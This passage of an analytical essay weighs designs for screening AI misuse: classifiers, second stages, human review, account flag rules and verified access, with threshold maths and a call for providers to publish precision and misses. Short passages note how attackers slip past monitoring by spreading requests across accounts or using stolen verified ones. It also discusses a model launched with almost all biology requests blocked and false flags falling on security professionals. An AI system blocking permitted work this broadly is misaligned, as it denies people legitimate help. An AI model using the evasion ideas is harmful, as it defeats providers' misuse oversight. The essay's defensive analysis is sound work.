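Money is another barrier. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for work on open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services. These programs could help a hospital or a volunteer software project, but they don't solve the problem for a researcher who lacks the required credentials.

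### Shared, stolen and replacement accounts

Counting flags by account works only if each account corresponds roughly to one person. If ten ordinary developers share an account and each averages half a false flag a month, the account has a 56% chance of reaching five flags in a given month. A company can solve this by supplying a correct identifier for each end user.

A stolen account causes the opposite problem, because the attacker benefits from an honest user's history. If the owner is verified, the thief may also get advanced cyber tools. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal, and short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen credential works. The attacker who used a company's API key for about three weeks would have had at most one week if the key had expired after seven days, unless they stole its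 replacement. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access and no longer allows long-lived API keys there.

Account history can help detect stolen credentials because a thief's activity may suddenly differ from the owner's. But an honest developer's activity can also change suddenly when they start a security review or respond to a break-in. A provider can often tell these cases apart by contacting the owner through a separate, trusted channel, since the owner of a stolen account wants to stop the thief.

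Banned users who open new accounts also start without the flags from their old ones. Identity checks make returning harder for those who want verified access, but OpenAI acknowledges that its verification vendor could fail and that its controls may not recognize everyone who returns under another identity. Checking every user's identity would make returning even harder, but in the example month it would mean collecting documents from 99,900 innocent people to find 100 attackers.

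## Choosing a screening design

Checking everyone's identity to find 100 attackers would be absurd if the attackers wanted to deface websites, but perhaps reasonable if they were about to shut down a power grid. Defenders of broad filters similarly argue that false flags don't matter much when the harm is great enough. Anthropic gave this reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The argument holds only for some responses to a flag, because a wrongful ban harms a user far more than a wrongful fallback does.

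### When a flag justifies acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged request is malicious, B the benefit of stopping a malicious one, and C the cost of acting against a benign one. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose one unit is ten minutes of a developer's time, the loss assumed earlier for a false flag, and B is 1,000 units, or about 170 hours. A fallback that takes one unit is then justified if p is above 0.1%. A ban that takes 500 units, about two weeks of work, is justified only if p is above 33%. In the example month, 7.4% of flags are correct, which is well above the threshold for a fallback but far below the threshold for a ban.

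The table shows the precision each response needs, with invented costs and three values of B:

| Response | Cost to a benign user | B = 1,000 | B = 100 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Identity check | 20 | 2.0% | 17% | 67% |
| Ban | 500 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

A ban may also prevent more harm than a single fallback, because it stops everything else the attacker would have done with the account. If it prevented ten times as much harm, the threshold for a ban would fall from 33% to 4.8%. This assumes the attacker doesn't open another account.

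The rule applies to each group of requests that a provider could add to its flags, not just to the average flag. In the earlier safety margin example, overall precision was 7.4%, but only one in 81 of the flags the margin added was correct, or 1.2%. If B were 50, a fallback would need a precision above 2.0%, so the classifier would be worth running but the margin would not.

The harm from a false flag also differs between users. A fallback that wastes ten minutes for most developers could seriously harm someone investigating a break-in. If C were as large as B, flags would have to be right more than half the time to be worthwhile. OpenAI considers something like this when it grants Daybreak access, since one factor is the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

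### Net benefit

Doctors use a more general version of this rule, called decision curve analysis, to compare tests. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit of a test as

net benefit = recall × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, and these odds equal C / B. Suppose a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, so w is 1/9, and the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer.

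For fallbacks in the example month, w is 1/1,000 and the net benefit is 79 per million requests, which is as good as catching 79 of the 100 malicious requests in each million with no false alarms. If the provider banned someone for every flag, w would be 1/2 and the net benefit would be −420 per million, much worse than doing nothing.

Decision curve analysis also compares each test with acting on everyone. Sending every request to the weaker model would have a net benefit of −900 per million, and would do better than the classifier only if B were above about 50,000 units. Someone who thinks the harm is that great should want to withhold the model entirely. Anthropic came close to this position on biology, but blocking one subject affects far fewer users than blocking everything, because most never ask about it.

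### Why the benefit is hard to estimate

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to Peirce, who weighed the profit from correct predictions against the loss from wrong ones, and notes that both are unknown in most applications. A provider can estimate C, the harm from a false flag, by measuring how long users take to recover from one, but B, the benefit of a correct flag, is much harder to estimate.

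*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the expected harm from nine kinds of attack, based on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from a success. For one kind, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would increase each of these four factors. They disagreed much less about the chance of success than about the other three. Their estimates also varied more when the AI could do harder tasks, so B is probably most uncertain for the strongest models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet.

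Knowing exactly how much damage an attack would do is not enough to calculate B, because a blocked attacker may turn to another model. Tim Becker argues that real attackers use models they host themselves, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That is too sweeping, since Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse, but those attackers might have managed without Claude. B would fall from 1,000 to 100 if 90% of blocked attackers got equally good help elsewhere, and to 10 if 99% did. At 10, the example month's classifier would no longer be precise enough even for a fallback.

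B also changes over time. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by what an attacker gains over existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time could have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Blocking any particular task likewise becomes less useful as other models become able to do it.

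New models can raise B again. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. A blocked attacker may have no equivalent model, at least for a while. A fallback model still gives the attacker some help, so its benefit is only the difference between what the two models would have contributed.

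### Five designs compared

The table below uses the uneven version of the example month, in which 1,000 security professionals receive half of the false flags. I​n every row, a first classifier flags 80% of malicious requests and 0.1% of benign ones, giving about 100,000 false flags. The other assumptions are:

- The second stage flags 85% of the malicious requests it checks and 15% of the benign ones.
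- Human reviewers confirm 90% of the malicious requests they see and, by mistake, 10% of the benign ones.
- The account rules act on five flags in a month. With verified access, the provider judges 90% of the professionals separately, and no attacker is among them.

| Design | Malice caught | Benign accounts affected | Precision | Delay before action | Data retained | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
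| One classifier on every request | 80% of requests | About 40,000 | 7.4% by request | Almost none | None needed | Keeps interrupting security professionals |
| Two stages | 68% of requests | About 8,200 | 31% by request | Seconds | None needed | Both stages make the same mistakes |
| Two stages with human review | 61% of requests | About 1,300 | 80% by request | Hours, or weeks with a backlog | Flagged sessions | Too few reviewers, or tired ones |
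| Account rule | All 100 attackers | About 1,000 | 9% by account | About two days | Each account's flags | Catches nearly every security professional |
| Account rule with verified access | All 100 attackers | About 120 | 46% by account | About two days | Each account's flags, plus identity records | Attackers who steal or obtain verified accounts |

Precision per request and precision per account are not comparable. In the first row, 7.4% of flagged requests are malicious, but only 0.25% of flagged accounts are, because each attacker receives about 80 flags and counts as only one account.

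The second row is optimistic. The two-stage example in the earlier section had a cruder first stage and a precision of 1.0%. If the second stage here flagged half the benign requests it checked, precision would be 12% instead of 31%.

A provider can apply an account rule by counting flags, without keeping the conversations. Anthropic, for example, keeps its classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention. Reviewers, however, need to read the flagged sessions.

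Keeping records also burdens people who are never flagged. Vickers and colleagues call this kind of burden "test harm" and estimate it from the largest number of people one would test to find a single case if the test were perfect. Suppose a customer would accept storing the records of at most 500 accounts for each attacker found. The test harm is then 1 in 500. Only 1 in 1,000 accounts is malicious in the example month, so that customer would reject even a perfect account rule. However, Anthropic says it also uses retained data to find and reduce false positives.

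Real systems combine these designs. Fable 5 launched with two screening stages, according to SC Media. Anthropic also bans accounts and verifies some users. For API customers with zero data retention, OpenAI blocks individual requests as well as limiting accounts.

### The ranking at other base rates

Defenders of broad filters are right that the least precise design is often the best one for fallbacks. Adding a second stage removes 85,000 false flags but lets another 1,200 malicious requests through, which is worthwhile only if B is below about 71 units. With B at 1,000, the single classifier is the better choice, even though 93% of its flags are false.

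Human review is even harder to justify before a fallback. It would save benign users 13,500 units, but at five minutes per flag it would take 10,900 units of reviewers' time and miss another 680 malicious requests. It is worthwhile only if B is below about 4. Review makes more sense before a ban, where each mistake a reviewer corrects saves someone 500 units.

If misuse were ten times rarer or more common, with attackers and users behaving as before, precision would be:

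| Design | Ten times rarer | Example month | Ten times more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, by request | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |
| Two stages, by request | 4.3% | 31% | 82% |
| Two stages with human review, by request | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| Account rule, by account | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| Account rule with verified access, by account | 7.9% | 46% | 90% |

A different rate of misuse leaves the order within each kind of precision the same, but it can change the best choice. In the example month, a second stage is worthwhile for any B below about 71 units. That limit would rise to about 710 if misuse were ten times rarer and fall to about 7 if it were ten times more common. With B at 100, a provider should therefore use one classifier in the example month, but add a second stage if misuse is ten times rarer.

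Bans are more sensitive to the base rate. At a threshold of 33%, the account rule justifies a ban in the example month only if the provider has verified most of the professionals. If misuse were ten times more common, the rule would justify a ban even without verification. If misuse were ten times rarer, the rule wouldn't justify a ban even with verification, though it would then still justify an identity check. Since the plausible range for prevalence is wider than the range in this table, a provider that bans accounts automatically needs to check what share of its bans are correct.

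Totals also don't show how interruptions are distributed among users. Net benefit is the same whether 1,000 interruptions are spread across 1,000 developers or 20 penetration testers. A provider could reasonably choose a design with a lower net benefit because it spares the security professionals who would otherwise receive half of the false flags.

### One request or a campaign

Some harm takes only one answer, such as a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed. Other attacks need help with many steps. In the example month, each attacker sends 100 malicious requests:

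| Response | Malicious requests answered per attacker |
|---|---|
| Block each flagged request | About 20 |
| Ban the account at the fifth flag, without blocking requests | 5 or 6 |
| Do both | About 1 |

If a campaign needs 20 answers, blocking requests alone would let about half the attackers finish. The account rule would stop nearly all of them, even though it blocks nothing until the fifth flag.

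If a single answer is enough to cause harm, the account rule by itself is useless, because it acts only after the attacker has the answer. Even with both measures, 67% of attackers would get at least one answer before their fifth flag. Adding a second stage would raise that share to 85%, because it lowers recall from 80% to 68%. A broad classifier is the better choice against this kind of harm, although persistent attackers will often get past it.

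These figures assume that attackers keep to one account and that each malicious request is equally likely to be flagged. An attacker could instead send four malicious requests from each of 25 accounts and almost never reach five flags on any account. Verifying only professionals wouldn't prevent this. The provider would have to make new accounts harder to get or look for connections between accounts.

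### What providers would have to publish

Outsiders can't judge a design from the number of attacks it has blocked. They need four figures, each with its unit (requests, sessions or accounts) and broken down by topic:

1. The flag rate, with separate figures for fallbacks, refusals and bans.
2. Precision, from expert review of a random sample of flags. The provider would have to say whether the experts judged the user's intent or only whether the request broke a rule.
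3. Misses, from expert review of a random sample of unflagged traffic.
4. The share of appeals that the provider upholds, along with the number of actions and appeals.

The second figure takes little work to produce, since reviewing 1,000 flags at five minutes each takes 83 hours. The third takes much more, because malicious requests are rare among those not flagged. In the example month, a sample of 100,000 unflagged requests would contain about two malicious ones, and finding exactly two would be consistent with recall anywhere from about 53% to 97%.

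Sampling unflagged security requests more heavily would find more of the malicious requests that the screen missed. Suppose, as before, that 1% of requests concern security, that these include 90% of the malicious ones, and that the screen flags only security requests. A sample of 10,000 unflagged security requests would then contain about 11 malicious ones. The provider would still need a sample of other traffic to look for attackers whose requests don't resemble security work.

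Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish all four figures for cyber misuse:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch, for all topics; later only relative reductions | Expects to affect a "small portion" of API traffic, with no number |
| Precision of live flags | No figure | No figure, only results on test sets |
| Misses in unflagged traffic | No figure | No figure, only results on test sets |
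| Upheld appeals | 42,000 of 398,000, for bans of every kind | No figure for its cyber checks |

The few available figures are easy to misread. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK called Anthropic's 5% a "false-positive rate" and reported that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. The 5% is the share of all sessions flagged, so a higher rate among security prompts doesn't contradict it.

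The appeal figures are also ambiguous. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic upheld 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026 it upheld 11%, although the share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, would help distinguish between these explanations.

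Users can appeal only if they know that a safeguard has affected them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden some of Fable 5's safeguards because people can probe visible ones, which therefore must be more robust and take longer to build. When it made the hidden safeguards visible, it said customers would receive a reason for each flagged API request. That lets customers calculate their own flag rates and check a sample of the flags.

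Publishing overall error rates would give attackers little help, since they can already test which requests are blocked. Detailed results for each attack technique would be more useful to them, and a provider could show those to an independent auditor instead. Regulators can also require some disclosure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies content moderation data reported in templates set by the European Commission. But it covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and Anthropic notes that the templates don't always suit such a service. A template for misuse classifiers would need to include precision and misses as well as the number of actions taken.
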